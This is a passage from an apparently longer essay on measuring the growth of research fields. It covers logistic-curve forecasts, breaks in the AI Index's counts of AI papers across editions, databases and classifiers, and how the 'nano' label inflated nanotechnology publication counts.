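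Modis (1992), in *Prediction*, defends S-curve forecasts against this kind of objection, arguing that more good measurements make the estimated ceiling more reliable and that fear of making a mistake is no reason to give up the method. With Alain Debecker, Modis simulated data scattered around S-curves to see how the uncertainty depends on the number of points, their errors and how much of the curve they cover. In a young subject, the data cover only the early part of the curve. Monthly counts would give twelve times as many points, but the two curves in the table would still be almost the same over the same eight years.

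An analyst also has to decide whether the ceiling applies to the yearly or the cumulative count, because the two lead to different forecasts. Yearly output on the first curve in the table is about 270 papers in year 8, peaks at 750 around year 15, when the total passes half its ceiling, and falls back to about 270 by year 23. Fitting a logistic curve to the cumulative count therefore implies that researchers will eventually stop publishing on the subject. Fitting it to yearly counts instead implies that publication will level off at a constant rate and the cumulative total will keep rising in a straight line, as it did for determinants and matrices after 1880.

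Annual output on a narrow topic could either level off or fall towards zero. For all of science, limits on people and money point to constant annual output, since a workforce that has stopped growing still writes papers. Bornmann and colleagues fitted the logistic model they rejected to cumulative counts, so they tested whether annual output is heading towards zero, which does not follow from Price's argument.

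Yearly counts give earlier warning of a slowdown than the cumulative total does. On the same logistic curve, as the total rises from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, the growth rate of yearly counts falls from 29.4% to 24.0%, twice the drop in the total's growth rate. With a large and consistent database, an analyst might notice that growth is slowing. But a lost grant programme or a change of vocabulary can also slow growth, and a slowdown does not show how high the ceiling is.

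### Evidence that does help

The best evidence for a ceiling on the growth of science comes from the resources it uses, rather than from the growth curve itself. Price based his claim that science could not grow another hundredfold on the size of the labour force and of the economy. The share of national income spent on research in the United States has since risen from the couple of per cent in Price's book to 3.4% in 2024. The share is 2.7% in China, 2.1% in the European Union and 5.1% in South Korea. If research spending grew by 5% a year and the economy by 3%, the share would double every 36 years, and the American one would reach 10% in about 55 years. Few people would expect a country to spend that much, so growth in research spending will probably slow before then.

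Limits on the number of researchers or on funding limit the number of papers only if each researcher's output stays fixed. Tijssen and colleagues find that papers per academic researcher rose from 2.0 a year in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021, with no growth since 2015. They divide the whole world's papers by researchers in 47 countries and don't adjust for larger teams, so the true increase is smaller. Machine-written papers could make the number of papers depend much less on people and money. The limits can also rise, as they did when China and India began to train scientists in large numbers.

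Segmented regression shows that growth has already changed and keeps an analyst from averaging a fast period with a slow one, but it does not predict the next change. The line for 1809 to 1881 fitted that period very well, but extending it to 1952 would have overestimated the total number of papers by a factor of about 3.5. The line for 1881 to 1952 also fitted very well, but extending it to 2018 would have given less than half the actual total.

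Those two calculations are rough versions of a held-out test, in which the analyst fits a model to the earlier years only and compares its forecast with what happened later. Bornmann and colleagues scored their models on the same years they had used to fit them, so the scores measure how well the models describe the past. Goodstein's essay contains a blunter test. Price's 1961 journal curve, extended in a straight line, gives a million journals by 2000, but Goodstein put the real number in 1994 at about 40,000. Price counted every journal ever founded, including dead ones, which explains some of the gap, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

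Few new subjects have enough history for such a test. AI safety has about ten yearly counts, which leaves perhaps six for fitting a curve and four for checking it. If an exponential and a logistic curve both forecast those four years to within a few per cent, the analyst cannot use the data to choose between them, and any ceiling they report comes from having chosen the logistic curve.

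## The AI Index: how the number of AI papers changed with the database

Any forecast of that kind starts from yearly counts. For AI, a widely used source is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* gives a worldwide total of 496,010 papers for 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives 242,290 for 2022.

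The 2024 AI Index counts AI papers by a new method, which it also applies to earlier years. It shows growth of 1.1% in 2022, which puts 2021 at about 239,700 papers, less than half the previous edition's figure for that year. Comparing the previous edition's figure for 2021 with the new figure for 2022 could therefore give the false impression that AI research halved in 2022. A footnote mentions the new sources and method, but says the new numbers "differ slightly" from those in the previous edition.

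### Five editions and four methods

The next table compares those two editions with three others from Stanford HAI, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, supplied the counts for the first three editions. CSET merges several databases into one and removes the duplicates. The last column shows the average growth rate between the first and last totals in each edition.

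| Edition | Source | Languages | Classifier | Latest total | Growth in that year | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CSET corpus | English | CSET's first classifier | 334,497 (2021) | not stated | 6.8% from 2010 |
| 2023 | CSET corpus | English and Chinese | The same, plus Chinese keywords | 496,010 (2021) | not stated | 8.6% from 2010 |
| 2024 | CSET corpus, rebuilt | English | CSET's second classifier | 242,290 (2022) | 1.1% | 8.8% from 2010 |
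| 2025 | OpenAlex, computer science only | English | CSO Classifier | 242,740 (2023) | 19.7% | 9.1% from 2013 |
| 2026 | OpenAlex, computer science only | English | CSO Classifier | 257,890 (2024) | 6.3% | 8.8% from 2013 |

The totals differ by a factor of two, but the average annual growth rates are all between 6.8% and 9.1%. At those rates, the number of papers doubles every eight to ten and a half years. Growth in a single year is much less stable.

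The 2023 edition counts 161,513 more papers for 2021 than the 2022 edition did, a rise of 48%, after CSET added Chinese-language papers that it found with a list of Chinese keywords. Journal articles and theses make up 93% of the rise, and theses alone went from 1,140 to 29,880, as one would expect from adding Chinese papers to a corpus that already drew on China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database. But papers in repositories such as arXiv also rose by 15%, from 56,730 to 65,210, and nearly everything on arXiv is in English. Most of those extra papers had probably not reached the databases when CSET did its first count.

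The Chinese papers also changed the comparison between countries. In the 2022 edition, China's share of AI journal articles in 2021 is 31.0% and the American share is 13.7%. In the 2023 edition, the shares for the same year are 39.8% and 10.0%.

For the 2024 edition, CSET dropped the Chinese database and Dimensions, added OpenAlex and two other large catalogues, and switched to a new classifier. The chapter describes the result as covering English and Chinese papers, but its appendix describes an English-only subset, and the size of the total suggests that the appendix is right. The 2022 edition, which was also English-only, is therefore a fairer comparison. Between those editions, the total for 2021 fell 28%, from 334,497 to about 239,700, and the total for 2010 fell 46%, from 162,444 to about 88,000.

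The new method removed a larger share of the old papers than of the recent ones, which raised average growth from 2010 to 2021 from 6.8% a year to 9.5%. Late-arriving papers explain some of the increase. If the 2022 edition's figure for 2021 were 15% higher, as the repository papers suggest it should be, that edition's growth rate would be about 8%. The rest of the increase comes from the new sources and classifier, and CSET doesn't explain why they affected 2010 so much more.

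The new corpus also labelled papers differently. The 2023 edition has 85,094 conference papers for 2021 and describes a decline since 2019. The 2024 edition has 31,629 for the same year, up 39% from 2020. It also labels 96% of all AI papers in 2022 as journal articles, which is hard to believe of a field that publishes so much of its best work at conferences. (A paper can have more than one label, so the types add up to more than the total.)

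In 2025, Stanford HAI stopped using CSET's counts and began making its own. It takes the English-language papers that OpenAlex has filed under computer science and uses the CSO Classifier to match their titles and abstracts to a list of about 15,000 computer science topics. Stanford HAI acknowledges that this misses AI research in other fields, such as the social sciences. The new total for 2022 works out at about 202,800, 16% below the CSET figure. Stanford HAI again described the differences from earlier editions as slight.

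The 2026 edition keeps the 2025 method. Its growth rate implies about 242,600 papers for 2023, close to the 2025 edition's 242,740, so a reader can safely combine the two editions' totals into one series.

These breaks began before 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) warns that its counts of peer-reviewed papers differ from earlier ones because the provider, Scopus, had supplied an entirely new set of publications. The same chapter also uses Microsoft Academic, where AI conference papers grew by about 9% in total from 2010 to 2019, and arXiv, where AI papers grew from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020, or about 45% a year. Depending on the chart they chose, someone using that chapter could report that AI research was barely growing or growing very fast.

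### The false conclusion from joining editions

A natural way to build a long series is to take the latest total from each new edition as it comes out.

| Year | Latest total, joined across editions | Growth in the joined series | Growth within one edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 496,010 | | |
| 2022 | 242,290 | −51% | 1.1% |
| 2023 | 242,740 | 0.2% | 19.7% |
| 2024 | 257,890 | 6.2% | 6.3% |

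In the joined series, AI research collapses in 2022, stays flat in 2023 and begins a weak recovery in 2024. The patent data don't fit this pattern. Within the 2024 edition, the number of AI patents granted worldwide rose by 62.7% in 2022. Patents follow research with a delay, so this is loose evidence, but if AI research had just fallen by half, there would probably be signs of it somewhere. The patent counts also differ between editions. The 2024 edition gives 62,264 patents for 2022, while the growth rate in the 2025 edition implies about 94,500.

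A better way to join the editions is to compound their growth rates and ignore their totals, as statisticians do with price indexes when the basket of goods changes. Annual growth of 1.1%, 19.7% and 6.3% compounds to 29% over three years, or about 8.8% a year, close to the long-run average in the table of editions. This removes the jumps caused by changes in method, but it keeps any error in each edition's growth rate. The latest year's rate is the most likely to be wrong.

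### Indexing lag

Because of indexing lag, the growth rate that an analyst measures for the latest year is

measured growth = (1 + true growth) × (share of latest year indexed / share of previous year indexed) − 1

Suppose a field grows by 10% a year, and the database holds all of last year's papers but only 92% of this year's. Measured growth is 1.10 × 0.92 − 1, or 1.2%. If the database is always 92% complete for the newest year, every annual report will show growth almost stopping in its final year, and the next report will revise that year's growth up to 10%.

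The 1.1% growth rate for 2022 may reflect incomplete data. Stanford HAI stopped the series at 2022 because of the delay in updating publication data, but the counts were still only a year or so old. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project that publishes tools for exploring the same corpus, cautions in its *Documentation* that data from the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. The 19.7% growth rate for 2023 is also hard to interpret, because nobody has published the 2022 and 2023 totals by both methods.

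Stanford HAI published the 2022 edition in March 2022 with a total for 2021 and a warning that it might be too low. It kept 2021 as the latest year in the 2023 edition, explaining that it can take until the middle of a year to capture all of the previous year's papers.

A paper often appears on arXiv months before it appears in a conference or journal, and a database may list it as a preprint until someone updates the entry. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported about 83,000 conference papers for 2023, or 34.3% of the total. The 2026 edition reported 62,030 for 2024, a quarter fewer, although attendance at the large AI conferences rose by more than a fifth that year. Stanford HAI gives this lag as a possible cause of the drop.

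### Four ways to find an AI paper

The choice of classifier affects the count of AI papers as much as the choice of database. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) at CSET tested four classifiers on the same 72.6 million papers, all published since 2010 and with at least one citation to or from another paper.

The first method was a keyword search of titles and abstracts, with 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. The second scored how closely each paper's text matched descriptions of academic fields drawn from Wikipedia articles and their sources. It counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three best-matching subfields. The third was a language model trained on arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and volunteer editors check the tags. It learned to recognise papers with any of six AI tags, including computer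 vision and robotics. The fourth used research clusters and counted every paper in a cluster as AI if an older classifier or a keyword search identified most of the cluster's papers as AI.

They also tested each method on 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, nearly all of which it should have identified as AI papers, and on arXiv papers, using the editors' tags as the correct labels.

| Method | Papers found | Found by no other method | Recall on top conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | With a Chinese institution |
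|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 28% | 50% | 79% | 62% | 44% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 22% | 44% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 23% | 81% | 89% | 87% | 38% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 10% | 76% | 89% | 72% | 35% |

Together, the four methods picked about five million papers. Of these, 2.6 million were picked by at least two methods, and about 595,000, or 12%, by all four.

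The fields-of-study method and the arXiv classifier each found about 2.7 million papers, but the similar totals don't show that the methods agree, because only 56% of the papers that one method picked were also picked by the other. The fields-of-study method found the most papers but missed more than half of those from the leading conferences. A large part of its total must therefore come from elsewhere, and some of that is probably not AI research.

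The arXiv classifier did best, but the conference test favours it because many of the conference papers are also on arXiv and were in its training data. Some of its apparent misses also look reasonable, such as a 2013 study of the anonymous online market Silk Road, which counted as a miss because it appeared at a web conference on the list. Schoeberl and colleagues recommended the arXiv classifier for English papers, and CSET used this kind of classifier for the 2024 AI Index.

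The classifier's 89% precision was measured on arXiv papers, about 16% of which were on AI, and it would be lower in a general database, where AI papers are rarer. The test results imply that the classifier wrongly selected about 2% of the non-AI papers. If only 4% of a database's papers are on AI, then in every 1,000 papers the classifier would find about 35 of the 40 on AI and wrongly select about 19 of the other 960. The count would be 54, which is 35% too high, and only 64% of the selected papers would be on AI. The true error is probably smaller, because the non-AI papers on arXiv are mostly mathematics, physics and other computer science, which are easier to confuse with AI than history or medicine.

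Classifier errors affect growth as well as totals. If AI papers rise from 2% to 8% of a database while the classifier's error rates stay the same, its count rises from about 37 to 88 per 1,000 papers. The true share quadruples, but the count grows only 2.4-fold because the first count already included papers wrongly classified as AI.

Keyword lists can also distort growth, in either direction. CSET wrote its list in 2019 and 2020, and it has no entry for "transformer", the design behind today's chatbots, or for "large language model". The list misses papers that use only the newer terms, and their number rises every year, so a count based on it would understate recent growth unless someone updates it. Updating the list, however, creates a break between counts made before and after the change.

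The test covers only totals since 2010, not yearly counts, so it cannot show whether the four methods would disagree about growth. The AI Index gives a partial answer. Its figure for average growth over the same eleven years varied between 6.8% and 9.5% depending on the edition, partly because the database changed.

### When the database changes underneath

An analyst who keeps the same classifier can still get a different curve from one year to the next, because databases revise old records as well as adding new ones.

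The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that CSET removed Web of Science from its merged corpus (MAC) to rely more on open data. The change removed about 7% of the publications. CSET found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on overall figures. If the loss was also even across years, it would not change the growth rate, but the announcement doesn't report whether it was. If someone adds a new year from the updated corpus to an old download, the loss falls entirely on the new year, and real growth of 10% would show up as about 2% (1.10 × 0.93 ≈ 1.02).

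The same update corrected the institutions and countries attached to papers and added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but some countries' counts went down. It also moved some papers to different research fields. CSET has lost access to many Chinese journals that earlier versions of the corpus covered, so a recent fall in the corpus's count of Chinese papers may only reflect the missing journals. The corpus also omits unpublished research, which matters more now that companies build nearly all the leading models.

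Many readers see these counts secondhand. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses CSET's data and updated its chart on 22 October 2025, six days after the date CSET's change log gives for the revision. A copy of the chart saved earlier that year may differ from the current one, even in its figures for 2015. CSET's counts of AI safety papers come from the same corpus, so the same revisions can change them.

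OpenAlex made two large corrections in 2026. The first, described by Mantena, an engineer at OpenAlex, used a new classifier to change the document type of 49.6 million works, about 10% of the catalogue. The number of conference papers rose from 2.8 million to 18.2 million, and the number of articles fell by 9.1%, from 264.5 million to 240.3 million. On a sample of 1,000 works that three language models had labelled independently, the old types were right 69% of the time and the new ones 78%.

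The change moved papers between document types without adding or removing any, so a count of all types should be unaffected. But many analysts count only articles, to leave out editorials and other minor items, and their counts would drop. A count of conference papers would rise more than sixfold. The correction matters especially for AI because so much of its research appears at conferences. The AI Index has partly avoided the problem by matching OpenAlex records to DBLP, which classifies publication types more carefully.

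The second correction merged 27,728 duplicate journal records in OpenAlex, in which the same journal appeared under an old name, a translated name or a different spelling. This corrected the journal information for more than six million works. For example, 85,611 papers from *JAMA*, the American medical journal, had been listed under its full title as if it were another journal. An analyst who defines a subject by a list of journals would have missed the papers filed under the duplicates. After the merger, the same list returns more papers, and the codes of the duplicate records no longer work.

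Both changes improved OpenAlex, but comparing a count from before a correction with one from after it can be misleading.

Missing information can distort comparisons between countries even when the total is sound. OpenAlex had no country for 20.7% of the 2023 AI papers in the 2025 edition of the AI Index, and for 39.3% of the 2024 papers in the 2026 edition. The share of every named country or region in the chart fell at the same time, as the first two columns show.

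| Country or region | 2023, all papers | 2024, all papers | 2023, known country only | 2024, known country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |

In the raw counts, China's output of AI papers fell by nearly a fifth in a year when the world total grew. Among papers with a known country, however, China's share did not change and the American share rose slightly. This comparison assumes that the papers with no known country come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which may not be true. Stanford HAI attributes the jump in papers with no known country to a probable change in the data.

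The split by type of institution is harder to correct. Universities' share of AI papers fell from 84.9% in 2023 to 68.1% in 2024, while governments' share rose from 4.9% to 12.4%. Stanford HAI had already excluded papers with unknown institutions from both figures. A real shift that large in one year is very unlikely, so probably either the missing records belong disproportionately to universities or OpenAlex changed how it classifies institutions.

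### Checks a reader can make

Most of these errors disappear if the counts for every year come from one snapshot of the database, downloaded on a single date. When that isn't possible, a reader can compare the two sources' counts for a year they both cover before joining them. Joining the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index is reasonable because their counts for 2023 are within 0.1% of each other. It isn't reasonable to join the 2023 and 2024 editions, whose counts for 2021 differ by a factor of two.

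The curve should leave out the latest year, or the latest two if it uses CSET's corpus. For the 2026 edition, that means stopping at 2023 and not treating the 6.3% growth in 2024 as a slowdown from 19.7%. Someone who needs the latest year can look up how much the latest-year figures in earlier editions were later revised, provided that the method stayed the same.

AI's share of computer science papers is often a safer measure than the number of AI papers. If a database loses a tenth of its computer science papers at random, the number of AI papers falls by about a tenth but the share stays about the same. In the 2025 edition, the share rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023. The number of AI papers grew about 2.4-fold over the decade while the number of computer science papers grew by only about 23%, so most of AI's growth came from its rising share of the field. Some of that rise may be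 relabelling, which cannot be detected from the share.

Machine learning's reported share of AI papers fell from 75.7% in the 2025 edition to 37% in the 2026 edition, although the number of machine learning papers rose from 183,780 to 195,890. The share seems to have fallen because the 2025 edition divided by the number of papers and the 2026 edition by the number of topic labels. A paper can have several labels, and dividing 195,890 by the sum of all the labels in the 2026 chart gives 37%.

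Repeating the count with a second classifier tests whether the growth depends on how AI is defined. The two counts should be compared by growth rate, because two classifiers can reach the same total with different papers. A keyword search is an easy second method if its terms cover the vocabulary of both the early and late years.

If the two rates differ, someone has to read a sample of the papers that the classifier labelled as AI. Reading 200 randomly chosen papers from an early year and 200 from a late one gives the precision in each year to within about six percentage points. If precision fell from 90% to 70%, the true number of AI papers grew by a factor about 22% smaller than the count suggests. Recall is harder to check because it requires papers that the classifier should have found. The leading AI conferences are a convenient source of these, and running the test separately for each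 year would show whether the classifier misses a larger share of them as the field changes.

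## Nanotechnology: growth under a new and well-funded name

Reading a sample of papers can show whether they belong to a subject, but not whether researchers would have written much the same papers under another name. Nanotechnology is a good case for studying this because governments began spending heavily under that name at a known date. The word covers research and engineering on structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), a scale at which materials often behave differently than they do in bulk.

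President Bill Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January 2000. According to *Nano-Bio-Genesis*, a history of the field, the programme more than doubled federal funding to almost $500 million for 2001, and the budget passed $1 billion for 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) puts the total for 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion. According to the official account in *Nanotechnology Facts*, physicists, chemists, biologists and engineers were already working on connected problems at the nanoscale, and the Initiative was meant to help them learn from each other.

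### The growth curve

The easiest way to find nanotechnology papers is to search for nano*, which matches every word that begins with "nano". That search misses relevant work without the prefix, and it picks up papers on sodium nitrate (NaNO₃), nanoplankton and the dinosaur *Nanotyrannus*. *Refining search terms for nanotechnology* (Porter, Youtie and colleagues, 2007) describes a longer search built by a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. This search adds terms such as "quantum dot", "self-assembly" and "fullerene" (a cage-shaped carbon molecule), then removes false matches.

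In *Capturing new developments in an emerging technology* (2012), Arora, Porter and colleagues updated the search and applied it to Web of Science. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals and percentages.

| Year | Papers found | Share with a nano* word | With a nano* word | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14,636 | 22% | 3,200 | 11,400 |
| 2000 | 25,512 | 39% | 9,900 | 15,600 |
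| 2005 | 54,329 | 65% | 35,300 | 19,000 |
| 2010 | 93,262 | 76% | 70,900 | 22,400 |

The count of nanotechnology papers was 2,383 in 1990 and rose 39-fold over the next twenty years. Much of that rise came from the database, Web of Science, which expanded its journal coverage in 1991. The count tripled that year to 7,139. Measured from 1991, the rise is 13-fold.

Growth was already fast before the Initiative, at 11.8% a year from 1995 to 2000. It rose to 16.3% a year over the next five years and then fell back to 11.4%. Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*, continued the count with a broader search and more databases. They found 98,427 papers for 2007, 149,950 for 2012 and 216,459 for 2017. (Their figure for 2007 is higher than the older search's figure for 2010, so nobody should join the two series.)

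Wang and colleagues concluded that the field showed no sign of an S-curve, because the count was still rising strongly in roughly a straight line. But a straight line means percentage growth is falling, and in their figures it fell from 8.8% a year in 2007–2012 to 7.6% in 2012–2017. An S-curve some way below its ceiling would look much the same.

### How the total depends on the terms

Huang, Notten and Rasters (2008), in *Nanotechnology publications and patents*, ran six published searches on the same database for the same year, 2006.

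| Search | Articles from 2006 |
|---|---|
| All articles in ten core nanotechnology journals | 9,027 |
| nano* alone | 39,889 |
| nano* plus expert keywords, first European study | 46,177 |
| nano* plus expert keywords, second European study | 47,002 |
| Porter and colleagues' search | 57,900 |
| nano* plus keywords extracted by software and checked by experts | 86,751 |

The largest count is almost ten times the smallest. But the four searches that add keywords to nano* gave the same ranking of the top ten countries, so comparisons between countries are safer than totals. The ten core journals gave a different ranking and a much larger American share. The other searches, even combined, missed 35% of the articles in these journals, so those articles are not simply a core subset of the larger sets.

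Porter and colleagues pointed out that the choice of definition could change the total much more than this. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, used it to mean building tiny machines by placing individual atoms and molecules. Under that definition, Porter and colleagues estimated, the count for 2005 would be closer to 500 papers than 50,000. If the subject included all research on novel properties at the nanoscale, the total might be 10 or 100 times larger than theirs. They saw no absolute standard for choosing between definitions, and warned that asking scientists to judge would not settle the question, because scientists had a financial reason to call their work nanotechnology.

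### How a name inflates a count

Relabelling begins when a funder sets money aside for a named subject. Researchers whose work could plausibly fit put the name in their grant applications, and then in the titles, abstracts and keywords of the resulting papers. Keyword counts then rise faster than the work, and policymakers may read the rise as a sign that the money is producing results. (Arora and colleagues note that policy documents, including a 2012 report by the US president's science advisers, cite findings based on their search.)

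For a search on the name alone,

growth in the count = (1 + growth in the work) × (1 + growth in the share using the name) − 1

From 2000 to 2010, the number of papers with a nano* word grew 7.1-fold, or 21.7% a year. The number found by the broader search grew 13.8% a year, and the share of those with a nano* word grew 6.9% a year (1.138 × 1.069 ≈ 1.217). Charting nano* alone would therefore have overstated the field's growth by about eight percentage points a year, even if the broader search measured that growth perfectly.

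The broader search also includes nano*, so 13.8% is probably too high as well. If a chemist's 1998 paper on catalyst particles matched none of the other terms, but a similar paper in 2005 used the word "nanoparticles", the second paper would count as growth. The papers without a nano* word grew by only 3.7% a year, which is a rough lower limit because researchers who adopted the prefix moved their papers out of this group. The work itself probably grew at some rate between 3.7% and 13.8% a year. World science was growing at about 5%, so the keyword data alone cannot show that nanoscale research outgrew the rest of science.

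A count of papers can also understate the work when a field's name goes out of favour, as happened when researchers avoided the name "AI". A newer name can come to cover older topics, as "AI safety" has done.

### Evidence that researchers renamed older work

Several people in or near the field described the renaming as it happened. In *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003), Drexler complained that researchers were relabelling work they had done for decades as nanotechnology. He had a stake in the matter, because little of the money was going to the molecular machines he had in mind. The chemist Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to nanotechnology, said in the same article that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and "dressing (their research) up" with the name.

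For *Toxicology as a nanoscience?* (2006), Kurath and Maasen interviewed fifteen leading toxicologists in four countries who were studying the health effects of nanoscale particles. Research on harmful particles had grown out of studies of asbestos and coal mining long before the nanotechnology programmes, and it depended on money from industry and government. Nearly all the interviewees thought toxicology had to reposition itself. Kurath and Maasen concluded that toxicologists were joining the new field while continuing their previous research and defining their topics only vaguely. The interviewees were chosen for what they could contribute, not as a representative sample, so the study shows how an older subject could come under the new name, but not how many toxicology papers did.

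Colloid science, the study of fine particles dispersed in another substance, is an obvious candidate for renaming as nanotechnology. In *What is this thing called nanotechnology?*, on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones listed it among the fields that had dealt with the nanoscale for many years. In *Trajectories in nanotechnology*, a researcher who had made micelles, clusters of soap-like molecules 5 to 10 nanometres wide, asks what "nanomicelles" are supposed to be. These micelles were already nanoscale, so the prefix adds nothing. According to *Nanopesticides and Nanofertilizers* (2015), authors called many pesticide formulations "nano" mainly to attract attention and perhaps to make publication easier.

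Government officials and scientists also looked for a name. *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology* (2013) traces how scientists at the US Department of Energy in the 1990s tried to present materials research to suit the politics of the time. "Nanotechnology" was one of several candidate names and, according to the study, the others were equally valid.

Patents are read by experts, which provides a check on the "nano" label. When the European Patent Office searched its documents for nanotechnology keywords, a high percentage of the results did not belong to the field. Huang and colleagues suggest that applicants were using "nano" as a buzzword. The office then created its own tag to help its examiners identify nanotechnology patents. Porter and colleagues found that patents rose 5.4-fold from 2000 to 2005, while papers rose 2.1-fold. They relied mostly on keyword searches to find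 the patents, so the rise may not be independent evidence of progress.

None of this gives an estimate of how many papers changed only their name. Some of the growth was certainly new research. The scanning tunnelling microscope (1981) and the atomic force microscope (1986) let researchers see and move matter at this scale for the first time. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, was so new that the original Georgia Tech search, drawn up in 2005 and 2006, did not include the word. Much of the later growth came from countries that had published little on the subject before. Between 2007 and 2017, yearly nanotechnology papers rose from 58 to 3,496 in Saudi Arabia and from 94 to 2,100 in Pakistan. Researchers there had no large older literature to rename, although their countries' output may have been growing in other subjects too.

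### Tests that separate new work from new names

An analyst can distinguish new research from relabeled research by following a fixed set of authors. Suppose 100 research groups publish 200 papers on catalyst particles in 1995 and 200 in 2005, and the number with "nano" in the title or abstract rises from 20 to 150. The keyword count has risen 7.5-fold, but the number of papers on catalyst particles has not changed. If the extra "nano" papers come instead from new groups, or from old groups that have changed materials and methods, the growth is real. Porter, Arora, Wang and their colleagues counted papers without following individual authors, so their curves cannot show how much of the growth was relabeling.

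*Impact of Nanotechnology on Chemistry* (2012), from an International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry project led by Javier Garcia Martinez and Sanjay Mathur, found that nanotechnology's share of papers in a fixed set of chemistry journals rose from 12% in 1996–1997 to 26% in 2006–2007. The share passed 50% in *Chemistry of Materials* and reached 40% or more in *Macromolecules*, but was only about 10% in organic and medicinal chemistry journals. The name therefore spread furthest in subjects that already dealt with nanometre-sized objects, such as polymer molecules. Relabelling existing work would produce that pattern, but so would real growth in materials research.

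Grieneisen and Zhang (2011), in *Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, provide stronger evidence. They found that the share of records matching nano* in journals devoted to nanotechnology rose from 21.5% to 80% in twenty years, according to a summary in Advanced Science News, *What's in a Name?* (2011). These journals covered nanoscale research throughout, so most of the rise should reflect a change in vocabulary, though some could come from new journals joining the group.

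Reference lists can also help distinguish renamed research from new research. Papers in a renamed line of research should still cite the older colloid or materials papers, while papers in a new one should cite mostly recent work and combine literatures that were rarely cited together before. An analyst has to check which papers are cited and how old they are, because the kinds of journals cited can be misleading. Porter and colleagues describe Rafols and Meyer's comparison of two projects in biological nanotechnology that cited a similar mix of journals, even though one combined two previously separate lines of research and the other used knowledge its scientists already had.

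Citations can identify papers in a field even if they don't use its name. Huang and colleagues describe how Zitt and Bassecoulard started with about 122,000 papers found by keywords, identified the core literature that these papers cited, and then collected other papers citing that core. The final set had 178,000 papers, 46% more than the keywords had found. To test for relabelling, an analyst would build such a set for each year and compare its growth with that of the keyword count. If the set grew by 5% a year and the keyword count by 20%, most of the difference would come from relabelling. Zitt and Bassecoulard's set can't show a difference in growth because it is a total for a few years around 2000.

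Grant applications may help too, because they show what researchers tell funders. *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* (2026) compares the wording of grants with that of papers. If a name is common in a group's grants but rare in its papers, the group probably used it to appeal to funders. The method would miss researchers who used the name in both, as many in nanotechnology seem to have done.

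### Whether a label can create a field

A shared name can change research as well as describe it. People who had published in separate journals may start to read each other's papers, attend the same conferences and train students together. Rip and Voß, in *Umbrella Terms*, argue that "nanotechnology" became the name of an established field, whereas "sustainability research" has done so only in part, because other labels compete with it. Web of Science opened a nanotechnology category in 2005 with 27 journals, and by 2017 it had 92. Toxicologists got their own journal, *Nanotoxicology*, in 2005, although some of those Kurath and Maasen interviewed wanted to keep the old and new areas apart.

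*Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* (Arora, Youtie and colleagues, 2013) examines the nano-prefixed terms used in papers. In 2000, these clustered tightly around a few general terms such as "nanostructure". By 2010, researchers were also using many more specialised terms. Pure relabelling would need only the general words, so the growth of a technical vocabulary suggests that researchers were making finer distinctions. However, Arora and colleagues say they cannot fully separate this from the influence of policy. As a further caution, an editor recalled in Advanced Science News that authors invented names freely, and that one submitted a paper on "nanocloudberries".

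In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, Jones found it tempting to assume that if the funding dried up, scientists would relabel their work again. Wang and colleagues report that papers by US authors rose 59% between 2007 and 2017, although American funding had declined. That counts against the view that the name was only a way to get grants, but the test was mild because the US government still requested $1.4 billion for 2019 and China had maintained or increased its spending.

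### The trillion-dollar forecast

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation projected a worldwide nanotechnology market of $1 trillion a year by 2015. Lux Research, a consultancy, found that sales of products incorporating nanotechnology were more than $50 billion in 2006. To reach $1 trillion by 2015, sales would have had to grow by about 40% a year. Over roughly the same period, the number of nanotechnology papers grew by about 8 to 11% a year.

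Sales of products that contain nanotechnology are a poor measure of what the technology contributed. If a $30,000 car has one part made with a nanomaterial, its full price could be counted in the market total, even if the part improved the car only slightly. Market totals can therefore grow through relabelling, much as paper counts can, and a total above $1 trillion would not show that nanotechnology had added that much value.

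The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015), written in the forecast's target year, describes most applications as incremental improvements to existing products, with generally modest economic and social benefits. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it describes much less change than the new industrial revolution that some analysts had predicted. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) was more positive. It reported huge advances in making and using nanomaterials since 2000, but still described the field as perhaps "poised to deliver" on its promises in manufacturing, energy and medicine.

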